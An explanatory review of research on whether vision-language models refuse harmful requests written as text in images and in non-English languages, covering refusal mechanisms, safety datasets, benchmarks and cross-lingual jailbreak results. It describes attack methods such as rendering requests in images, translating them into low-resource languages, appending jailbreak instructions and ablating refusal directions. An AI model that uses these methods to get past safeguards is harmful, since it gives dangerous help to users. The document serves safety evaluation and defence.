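# Harmful requests written in images in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and other non-English text: do vision-language models still refuse?

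## What has to go right for a model to refuse a request written in an image?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as typed text. Most general chat assistants are now vision-language models, and people use them to read menus, forms, screenshots and handwritten notes. Developers train these assistants to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on committing a violent crime, but most of that training uses typed English. A user can instead put the request in an image, in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi or any other language. The model then receives the request as rendered text, meaning words that are part of an image.

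To refuse a harmful request written in an image, a model has to read the words, understand them, and connect them with what it learned about harmful requests in typed English. A model that fails to read or understand the request can also appear safe, because it seldom gives useful help with it.

### From pixels to an answer

Suppose the request is in Hindi, in black letters on a white background. The model first divides the image into small square patches. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) gives the example of an image of 294 by 196 pixels, which makes 21 × 14 = 294 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The grid isn't aligned with the letters, so one character may fall across two patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and a smaller network, the projector, converts the vectors into the form the language model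 uses for typed words. Some designs reduce the number of vectors. The compact document-reading model in *LightOnOCR* (2026) merges each block of two by two patches before projection, which leaves a quarter as many. The language model then processes the image's vectors together with whatever the user typed, and writes its answer piece by piece.

A typical vision-language model does not produce a transcript of the text in an image. *See the Text* (2025) recounts that earlier systems ran optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters, and passed the result to a language model, whereas more recent models work directly from the raw image. A filter for typed text therefore has nothing to inspect, because the Hindi words exist inside the model only as patterns of numbers.

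Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, located the layers where those patterns start to matter. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, made copies with the text painted out, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two. When they removed that difference while the model was running, it lost much of its ability to read. The most sensitive layer was halfway through Qwen3-VL-4B, where reading accuracy fell by 69.6 percentage points. It was much nearer the input in InternVL3.5-4B (a fall of 75.3 points, at 6% of the depth) and Phi-4 (44.3 points, at 25%). They attribute this to design, because the Qwen models feed visual information into several layers while the other two insert all of it at the start. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B fits that account less well, since its most sensitive layer was at 93% of the depth. *From Retrieval to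 Recognition* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence. It reports that in two generations of Qwen models, the heads that transcribe image text overlap with those that do general copying and retrieval, so reading a picture seems to reuse mechanisms the language model already had.

Refusal training acts on the same language model. Developers show it harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, until it is likely to refuse harmful content. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten vision-language models for the neurons that drive refusal of typed harmful requests. They found an average of 88 per model, fewer than 0.01% of the total. Holding those neurons at the activity typical of safe requests cut refusals by 9 to 33 points. When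 they repeated the search with harmful pictures and a neutral typed question, they found at most nine neurons in any model, and switching those off had no systematic effect. These results suggest that refusal depends mainly on the model's text processing, and that words in a picture have to reach that processing to trigger a refusal.

Models differ in how far their safety training covers images. According to *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), early systems such as LLaVA 1.5 mostly inherited their refusals from the language model inside them, while later ones such as Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen 2.5 VL received further safety training after their developers had joined the visual and language parts. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) argue that human feedback on English answers makes a model sensitive specifically to the English phrasing of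 manipulative requests. They infer this from the answers of four commercial models and did not examine the models' internals, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Channel, language and script

Moving a request from typed English to Hindi in an image changes the channel, the language and the script, which goes from Latin to Devanagari. These can vary separately. Translating an English request into Spanish changes the language but not the script, and Hindi can also be written in Latin letters, as many people do on their phones.

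Script matters even when the language stays the same. In *BanglaShield* (2026), six language models judged whether typed Bangla prompts were safe. They labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe when the prompts were in Bangla script and 63.4% when they were in Latin letters. Weakness outside the Latin alphabet therefore cannot be the whole explanation. How often a model saw the language in that script during training probably matters more. *Script Gap* (2025) found a similar effect when models sorted health queries in Indian languages by urgency. Performance was 8.6% lower on average for queries in Latin letters, although the models' written reasoning showed that they had understood the patients' symptoms. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) argues that refusal tests must cover each written form because Bangla users switch freely between the two scripts and mix in English.

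Those results all come from typed text. Script matters in a second way when the text is in an image, because the vision encoder must tell the strokes of rendered Devanagari apart, whereas typed Devanagari reaches the model as exact character codes.

### Four conditions and three outcomes

Ignoring differences in script, a request can be typed or shown in an image, and it can be in English or another language, which gives four basic conditions. A study needs all four to find out whether models refuse non-English requests in images less often than the separate effects of image and language would suggest.

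Each reply is then classed as a harmful answer, a refusal or an off-target answer, which neither refuses nor helps. The harmful-answer rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share that the model explicitly declines. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, report off-target answers such as descriptions of imagined scenes, repetitive filler and irrelevant text. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), one harmful prompt got the reply that Kannada is a Dravidian language.

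Studies that don't count off-target replies separately can badly misjudge how often attacks succeed. Some count every reply without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, which Ren and colleagues criticise and replace with three shares that sum to one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored the same 150 replies to typed requests in low-resource languages (languages with little training text) in several ways. One scorer found 96.0% successful attacks and another 2.7%. Of one model's 50 replies, 31 only translated the request back into English. *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, counts off-target replies separately for both harmful and harmless prompts. On the harmless prompts, these replies were more common in the African languages than in English, which suggests poor comprehension, since there is no reason to evade a harmless prompt.

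*Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) gives the most complete small example of the four conditions. The researchers translated harmful prompts from English into six other languages and sent each one either as typed text or as an image of a single line of black type on white, with no accompanying text. A second language model labelled the replies. The table below shows the English and Slovenian results for GPT-4.1 mini, with the remainder in the last column.

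| Condition | Harmful answers | Refusals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 1% | 87% | 12% |
| Rendered English | 5% | 81% | 14% |
| Typed Slovenian | 2% | 79% | 19% |
| Rendered Slovenian | 21% | 54% | 25% |

Putting the request in an image raised the rate of harmful answers by 4 percentage points in English, and typing it in Slovenian instead of English raised the rate by 1 point. If these effects simply added up, the rate for Slovenian requests in images would be about 6%, less than a third of the actual figure. But all seven languages in the study use the Latin script, so it separates the effect of images from the effect of language without testing the effect of script.

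Other studies define their text and image conditions differently. Malik and colleagues test twelve languages in several scripts, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Hindi and Urdu. They pair each typed request with a black image, and each rendered request with a harmless typed instruction to follow the text in the image. Ford and colleagues compare English with Mexican Spanish on 363 requests, with and without an image, but only 89 of their image versions put the text inside the image. The rest combine typed text with a separate image, so the study's "multimodal" condition includes more than rendered text.

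### Splitting the harmful-answer rate

A harmful answer to rendered text requires that the model reads the request, does not refuse it, and then produces something usable. Let r be the chance that the model reads and understands the text, q the chance that it refuses once it has done so, and c the chance that an unrefused answer is usable. The harmful-answer rate H is then

H = r(1 − q)c

and the explicit refusal rate is about rq. Off-target answers make up the remainder, whether the model failed to read the request or read it and answered badly.

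Two hypothetical models show why it matters to separate reading a request from refusing it. Model A can read only a tenth of the requests and never refuses, while Model B reads nearly all of them and refuses nine in ten.

| Hypothetical model | r | q | c | Harmful answers | Refusals | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 7.6% | 85.5% | 6.9% |
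| A, after learning to read | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8 | 72% | 0% | 28% |

Models A and B would rank equally in a table that showed only harmful-answer rates. But if A's developer improved only the model's reading ability, its harmful-answer rate would rise from 8% to 72%. Each additional point of reading ability adds 0.8 percentage points to the harmful-answer rate in Model A and 0.08 in Model B. Malik and colleagues call A's condition "safety-by-failure".

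*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) divides harmful answers by unrefused replies to measure how dangerous a model is once it engages. This ratio does not repair the comparison, because it is 8% for Model A and 52% for Model B, which makes Model B look far worse even though its refusals work. The study also measures a comprehension rate, which is the quantity missing here (r), and warns that a low value confounds every other figure. If r is estimated independently, for example from harmless text in the same script and layout, q is the refusal rate divided by r.

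Even without one, the published rates limit the possible values of r and q. The formula assumes that a model must read a request to refuse it or give a harmful answer, so r must be at least the sum of the refusal and harmful-answer rates. For GPT-4.1 mini on rendered Slovenian, r is between 75% and 100%, and q is between 54% and 72%. On rendered English, q is between 81% and 94%. The ranges for q do not overlap, so poor reading alone cannot explain the Slovenian result, provided the judge rarely labelled one reply as both harmful and refused and the formula's assumptions roughly hold.

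A model can sometimes refuse without reading the text in an image. When Ren and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 Vision what text an image contained, it repeatedly declined, saying it could not identify people. If the hypothetical Model A gave a stock refusal to half of the pictures it could not read, its refusal rate would be 45% and it would look fairly cautious, but it would still give harmful answers 72% of the time after learning to read.

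Attaching a picture can also shift q, even if the picture is blank. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank image to requests typed out in full. Three of four commercially hosted models refused harmless questions on sensitive topics 23 to 51 percentage points more often (Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12% to 63%), while refusals of everyday instructions hardly changed on most of the models. On a matching set of harmful requests, the blank image reduced harmful answers by 5 to 18 points. Comparing a typed request that has no image with one rendered as an image therefore mixes the effect of changing the channel with the effect of attaching a picture. Malik and colleagues partly control for this by attaching a black image to their typed requests; Derner and Batistič have no such control.

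The requests that a model can read may also differ from the ones it misses, for instance by being shorter or blunter, and then q describes only the readable ones. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) had this problem after translating parts of harmful requests. Gemini could recover the content of 70.4% of the prompts, but translation affected which prompts it could recover, so the study uses its results for those prompts as a check and not as its main estimate.

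A model can also read text partially, which a single value of r does not capture. Ren and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5 could not transcribe the words in images of English requests. But when they matched each part of the encoded image to the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, the matches included fragments such as "method", "illegal" and "organ". A transcription test would have put r close to zero, yet the model complied fully with 48% of the harmful requests in that set.

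## How much safety training and testing covers non-English text in images?

The two main public datasets for training open models on image-text safety, VLGuard and SPA-VL, appear to be entirely in English. SPA-VL, the larger of the two, also excludes nearly all images that contain more than a few words. Public test sets cover many more languages, but most present non-English requests as typed text rather than inside images.

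### Two open training sets

Language models can lose some of their safety training when developers teach them to handle images. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model failed to refuse 26.5% of a set of typed unsafe questions, against 9.5% for the language model it was built from. They made the VLGuard dataset to repair this. Its training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful. Each harmful image comes with one instruction the model should refuse, and each harmless image with one it should answer and one it should refuse, which makes about 3,000 pairs of instructions and answers. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, wrote both. Its prompt and the paper's examples are in English, so the pairs almost certainly are too.

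The list of image sources gives a rough idea of how many VLGuard images contain text. Of the 2,000 images, 600 are memes and 200 are deceptive online adverts, which together make up 40%. The rest are personal photographs and pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, where any text would be incidental. The text in a meme is usually an insult or a claim for the model to judge and seldom a request to the assistant, although one printed example pairs an image containing medical advice with an instruction to follow that advice.

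Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, built a much larger set, with 93,258 training samples on 31,894 images. Each sample has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Google's Gemini wrote the questions, and the printed examples are again in English. The images come from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web pictures that includes many slides and book pages. To keep the focus on visual content, the researchers ran a text-recognition model and dropped every image with more than five words. That filter would remove most requests written as a sentence. They don't say which scripts the model could read, so some pages of Arabic or Hindi may have slipped through.

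Neither set deliberately teaches a model to refuse a Hindi or Arabic request in an image. That would matter less if refusals spread easily beyond the training examples, as they seem to in English. Zong and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA 1.5 on typed safety data and, separately, on VLGuard, then tested both versions on harmful English requests rendered as images. The original model failed to refuse 90.4% of the requests and the version trained on typed data failed to refuse 87.0%, while the version trained on VLGuard refused them all. Training on SPA-VL had a similar effect on a different test, which renders only a key phrase from each request. The same model's harmful-answer rate fell from 22.6% to 0.6% with one training method and to zero with another, even though the training images contained almost no text.

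A model could score zero on the first test just by learning to decline any request in the test's format, because all the requests share one layout and one typed instruction. Both tests were in English, so they don't show whether the same training would protect a model against harmful requests written in Hindi in an image.

The SPA-VL experiments also suggest how much data a developer might need if refusals do not transfer to a new script. With the first training method, the rate for rendered key phrases fell to 17.9% with 1,000 samples, 4.2% with 5,000 and 0.6% with 30,000. VLGuard needed far fewer samples, so the kind of example probably matters as well as the number.

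Some non-English material was already in these models' training data, but not as refusals. Zong and colleagues screened the ordinary training data of LLaVA 1.5 and another open model with a safety classifier and found harmful content that included multilingual prompts designed to get past safeguards.

### What the test sets contain

The best-known tests of rendered text are in English. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) introduced SafeBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, 50 on each of ten topics, with the whole request written in the image. Zong and colleagues took the rendered requests in their experiment from SafeBench. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes at most a key phrase in the image and gives the rest of the question as typed text. Each of its 1,680 questions comes with three images: a generated picture, the phrase in black on white, and the two stacked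 together. A third of the 5,040 image-text pairs therefore contain no rendered text.

Safety tests with typed prompts cover more scripts than tests with text in images. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, released XSafety, which has the same 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. Thirteen of its fourteen categories were translated into English from a Chinese dataset, so typed safety testing in Chinese was well under way by 2023.

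The table adds five sets that combine images with languages other than English, along with MultiJail, another typed test. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs, while *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains key phrases rendered in several scripts. The entries for MLLMGuard and MultiJail, and the size of Derner and Batistič's set, come from Shi and colleagues' comparison of earlier tests, which matches the original papers on the sizes of SafeBench, MM-SafetyBench and XSafety.

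| Set | Languages | Scripts | Text in the images | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard (training) | English | Latin | Memes and adverts, about 40% of images | 2,000 images |
| SPA-VL (training) | English | Latin | Five words at most | 93,258 samples |
| SafeBench | English | Latin | Whole request | 500 requests |
| MM-SafetyBench | English | Latin | Key phrase, in two of three image types | 5,040 pairs |
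| MLLMGuard | Chinese, English | Chinese, Latin | No rendered text | 2,282 items |
| XSafety | 10 | Latin, Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Japanese | No images | 28,000 prompts |
| MultiJail | Several | Latin and others | No images | 2,835 prompts |
| MSTS | 11 | Latin, Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Korean | Photographs, no rendered text | 4,400 prompts |
| Derner and Batistič | 7 | Latin | Whole request | 3,920 items |
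| Malik and colleagues | 12 | Several, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Devanagari | Whole requests and key phrases | Includes MM-SafetyBench in translation |
| Lingua-SafetyBench | 10 | Latin, Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic, Japanese | Key phrase, in about a third of pairs | 100,440 pairs |

The benchmark sizes count different things. XSafety's 28,000 prompts are 2,800 prompts in ten languages, and MM-SafetyBench's 5,040 pairs come from 1,680 questions. Lingua-SafetyBench is by far the largest set, but only 32,960 of its pairs, or 3,296 per language, come from the two image types with rendered phrases. Those pairs also include a typed question in the same language as the phrase. This is an easier reading test than an image that contains the whole request, because a model that can't read the phrase can still work from the typed question. In the other main part of the set, where the harm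 is in the typed request, Lingua-SafetyBench translated the typed text but kept the original pictures, including any words in them.

Language coverage is narrower than the totals suggest. Lingua-SafetyBench has Arabic and Chinese but no Hindi, Bengali, Urdu or Punjabi. MSTS has Hindi, Arabic and Farsi, but native speakers typed those prompts to accompany photographs, so the model never has to read those languages in an image. MSTS also has text-only versions that replace the photograph with words, but only for the English prompts. Researchers can use them to separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the typed words in English, but would have to write new prompts to do the same in Hindi. Of the sets in the table, only the one from Malik and colleagues puts Hindi text in images, so the evidence these sets provide about Hindi in images depends on one team's translations, fonts and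 scoring.

The larger non-English image sets also share source material. Malik and colleagues translated MM-SafetyBench's questions and key phrases into their twelve languages. Shi and colleagues took 43% of the image-led part of Lingua-SafetyBench from MM-SafetyBench and 16% from VLGuard, and 26% of the text-led part from XSafety. If both sets show the same weakness in Arabic, that is weaker evidence than the same result from two independently written tests. A model trained on VLGuard may also have seen the originals of some Lingua-SafetyBench images, depending on which ones Shi and colleagues reused.

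GPT-4 wrote the MM-SafetyBench questions to fit scenarios in OpenAI's usage policy. Nearly a quarter of them ask for legal, financial or health advice, and Liu and colleagues say the key phrases in those questions are typically not harmful. A translated version tests whether a model applies that policy in Arabic or Hindi, but it is a weaker test of how the model handles the harmful requests that Arabic or Hindi speakers actually make. XSafety has a related limitation because Wang and colleagues removed questions tied to Chinese culture, such as one about migrants and crime rates in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so that the rest would work in every language.

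Tests for guard models, the separate classifiers that screen an assistant's inputs or outputs, are divided in the same way. *MrGuard* (2025) describes most existing methods as centred on English and cites a guard that caught an unsafe English prompt but missed the same prompt in Chinese. *PGuard* (2026) presents a newer guard for text and images. Its safety-classification tests include eight image-text sets, and its multilingual tests include three sets covering between 10 and 17 languages. Only one of those three, Lingua-SafetyBench, includes images. A guard could therefore do well on nearly all of these tests without reading any non-English text in an image.

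### What closed laboratories' data leaves unknown

Public datasets may not reflect what commercial developers use. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that safety-training data exists for the Chinese models Baichuan and Qwen but is not public. Safety training as a whole may therefore be less English-heavy than the open data, which is mostly English. If a Qwen model refuses a harmful request in Chinese, Alibaba may have trained it to do so directly, so Qwen is a doubtful test of whether refusal transfers from English to Chinese.

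The same uncertainty affects every closed model. If an assistant refuses a harmful Arabic request in an image, its developer may have trained it on Arabic images, or its English training may have been enough. If it complies, the developer may have had no Arabic image data, or may have had plenty that did not work. More Arabic examples could help if the developer had none, but might do little if it already had plenty.

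Unpublished training data also makes it hard to compare refusals in English with those in other languages. Wang and colleagues avoided widely used safety datasets, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, because models might already have trained on them. Models may also have trained on SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench, which have been public since 2023. Training on the English versions would lower a model's rate of harmful answers in English, perhaps more than in the translations. The gap between English and Hindi would then exist partly because the model had already seen the English test. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing new requests in every language, but they could not measure it without access to the training data.

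A closed model, GPT-4V, also shaped the open data. It wrote VLGuard's refusals and chose most of the preferred answers in SPA-VL. An open model trained on either dataset therefore learns partly from what GPT-4V was trained to refuse, and OpenAI has not published the mix of languages in that safety training.

Outside researchers can test a closed model without access to its data, but their results go out of date quickly. In August 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, which gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.5% of the English MSTS prompts on average. The models' developers have since released several newer generations. Even for the 2024 models, a good result on English prompts with photographs is weak evidence of how they handle requests written inside an image in another script.

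Developers can publish refusal results without releasing training data, usually in a system card or model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. In the 2026 cards from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, the figure to look for is the refusal rate for requests written in images, broken down by language. Separate results for typed requests in each language and for English requests in images can't replace it. In Derner and Batistič's test, GPT-4.1 mini did well on typed Slovenian and on English in images, so a card with only those two results would have missed its weakness on Slovenian in images.

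A useful card would also include how often the model could read the text and how many replies were off target, so that readers could recognise safety-by-failure. It would make clear whether the developer tested the model alone or the finished product with its guard models switched on, because someone who builds an application on the bare model may not get the same protection.

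## Does refusal learned in English carry over to other languages when the request is typed?

Refusal learned in English carries over well to typed requests in Chinese and Arabic, less reliably to those in Hindi, and often poorly to those in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that three open models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Researchers disagree about whether models can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages, or can but still don't refuse.

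### From GPT-4 to newer models

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Human annotators labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages, against under 1% in English. The 79% is the combined rate for an attacker who tries all four languages, and no single language exceeded 53%.

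The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to these results. It gives the possible range for q, the chance that the model refuses a request it has understood.

| Language | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unclear | Range for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% | 96–97% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% | 94–96% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 92–93% |
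| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 81–86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 45–51% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 17–24% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 5–14% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 18–53% |

Guarani and Bengali have similar harmful-answer rates, but GPT-4 refused 81% of the Bengali requests and only 18% of the Guarani ones. Most of the Guarani answers were unclear. In unclear answers, GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether bad translations or GPT-4's weakness in the language caused these. Poor comprehension can't fully explain the drop in refusals, though, because even the top of the range for Zulu is far below the English refusal rate.

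Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages to build the MultiJail set. They sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and counted those below 0.1% as low-resource. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of prompts in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages, 4.1% in medium-resource ones and 10.2% in low-resource ones. For the older GPT-3.5, the rates were 0.6%, 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was about 13% both in this study, which classed the language as low-resource, and in that of Yong and colleagues, which classed it as mid-resource.

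A model can appear safe because it understands a prompt poorly. In a further experiment, Deng and colleagues added a widely shared English jailbreak instruction to the non-English prompts, and GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 80.9% of the time. When they translated the instruction as well, the rate fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They attribute the fall to the model no longer fully understanding the instruction.

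Newer models appear to do better, but a gap with English remains. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simply translating a harmful prompt is no longer an effective way past the safeguards of models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In longer conversations, however, human translation raised jailbreak success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 30%, so some of the apparent safety came from poor machine translation. Deng and colleagues had found little difference between human and machine translation in their nine languages (10.2% against 11.2% for GPT-3.5). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint testing exercise using human ratings, found that non-English safeguards tended to be slightly weaker than English ones, with large differences between types of harm.

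A low average rate of harmful replies can hide a high rate in one language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models access to a tool and tested them in seven languages. When models answered without calling the tool, 2.0% of replies were harmful overall. Qwen-3.5-27B produced none, while Gemma-4-31B reached 24.5% in Igbo. These figures exclude replies that followed a tool call, and all of Qwen's harmful replies came after one. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of prompts in English and between 35% and 55% in four West African languages, but it used only 14 prompts per language, so a single reply changes the rate by 7 points.

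Aziz and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages, but the models they tested are small and date from 2024. They use the same Common Crawl cutoffs as Deng and colleagues. The table shows the refusal rate on harmful prompts for some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
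| Chinese | 81.3% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| Hindi | 66.3% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |

The choice of model matters about as much as the language. Gemma refuses more often in Swahili than Qwen does in Arabic. The amount of web text in a language only roughly predicts refusal, since Llama does badly in Japanese, a high-resource language. Script is no better a predictor, since Qwen refuses less in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, than in Sinhala, which has its own script. High refusal rates in Chinese or Arabic may come from direct training in those languages rather than carryover from English.

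### How to find a refusal direction

Experiments inside the model can test more directly whether languages share a refusal mechanism. As a language model processes a prompt, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in English depends heavily on one direction in these activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the method to 14 languages. (They are not the team behind XSafety.)

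For each language they took 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model starts its answer. They averaged the two groups separately and subtracted one average from the other:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Repeating this at every layer and at several positions gives many candidates. The researchers removed each one in turn and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its answer with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry" in English. They discarded any candidate that disturbed the model's output too much in general, then kept the one with the largest effect on refusal words.

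There are two ways to test the chosen direction. Let u be d scaled to length one, and x the activations at some point in the model. Removing the direction, at every layer and position, means replacing x with

x′ = x − (x · u)u

and adding it, at a single layer, means replacing x with

x′ = x + αd

where α sets the strength.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations for harmful prompts average (5, 2) and those for harmless prompts average (1, 2). The difference d is then (4, 0), and u, which is d scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). A harmful prompt at (4.5, 3) has a score of 4.5 along u. Removing that component gives (0, 3), and the model should comply. Adding d at full strength to a harmless prompt at (1, 3) gives (5, 3), and the model should refuse. If both interventions work, the direction helps cause refusal and doesn't just accompany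 it. To test transfer, researchers compute d from English prompts and then remove or add it while the model processes Arabic ones.

### Does one direction work in every language?

Refusal learned in English carries over to most of the languages tested. Wang and colleagues removed the refusal direction computed from English prompts from models in the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language, including those with non-Latin scripts. In three of the models, removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to close to 90% or higher across the other languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 reduced compliance to zero in most languages.

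The exception was Yoruba, where the three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests before any intervention. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 reduced its Yoruba compliance only from 58% to 28%. Directions computed from Yoruba prompts also transferred poorly to most other languages.

The title limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses fairly reliably, so the finding is less surprising than "universal" suggests. But refusal in the source language doesn't have to be very reliable. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 13.5% of harmful requests in German, 14.9% in Chinese and 21.0% in Thai, and the refusal directions from all three still worked.

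*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The first three columns below show compliance with harmful requests, and the last shows how clearly harmful and harmless prompts separate in the model's activations (higher is clearer).

| Language | No change | English direction removed | English direction added | Separation |
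|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 99% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 88% | near 100% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | near 100% | 43% | 0.065 |

Belarusian behaves much like English, and its refusal direction also works on the other languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions have almost no effect. Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6%, about where it started, and didn't weaken refusal even in Bashkir. The English direction still affects both languages, although their own directions differ from it. Ivanova concludes that refusal transfers between languages to varying degrees and that similar directions don't reliably indicate similar behaviour.

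Tajik is also useful for testing whether script affects refusal, because it is close to Persian but uses Cyrillic letters. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian, while Ivanova's larger model refused only 8% in Tajik. The models and judges differ, and Tajik has far less text online, so this is only weak evidence that script matters. Ivanova also counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it is useless. In Belarusian, for instance, compliance was 24% but the attack success rate was 16%.

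Wang and colleagues argue that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, but that the remaining failures occur because harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the harmless prompts and the ones it refused. When the researchers shifted those prompts towards the refused group, the model refused at least 75% of them in every case.

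The researchers' measurements only partly fit this explanation. In Llama 3.1, the separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They attribute this to a compact cluster of harmful Yoruba prompts that still isn't well separated, which suggests that the score is a poor measure of whether the model will refuse. Before computing each language's direction, they also discarded harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. The parallel directions are therefore evidence about requests that at least partly trigger refusal, and weaker evidence about those the model complies with.

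### Recognising harm and acting on it

Aziz and colleagues argue that a model's activations usually encode the harmfulness of a prompt in a low-resource language, but that this often fails to trigger a refusal. They computed a single direction in the activations from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusals in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. They then scored prompts in the other languages along the same direction. In most of these languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This included some languages in which the model rarely refused.

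However, scores were lower overall in the low-resource languages. In the two-number illustration, suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 3. If harmful prompts in a low-resource language score about 2.5 and harmless ones about 0, a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly, but the model would refuse none of the harmful prompts. Consistent with this, adding the direction restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed more of it.

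This is good evidence that some information about harmfulness survives, but weaker evidence that the model recognises harm, because a classifier can use information that the model doesn't use. Restoring refusals doesn't show that the model recognises harm either, since adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless prompts too. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different datasets, so the scores may partly reflect differences in topic or style. In a further test with MultiJail's native-speaker translations, the best classifier for Gemma reached 93% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), but the harmless prompts still came from the original source.

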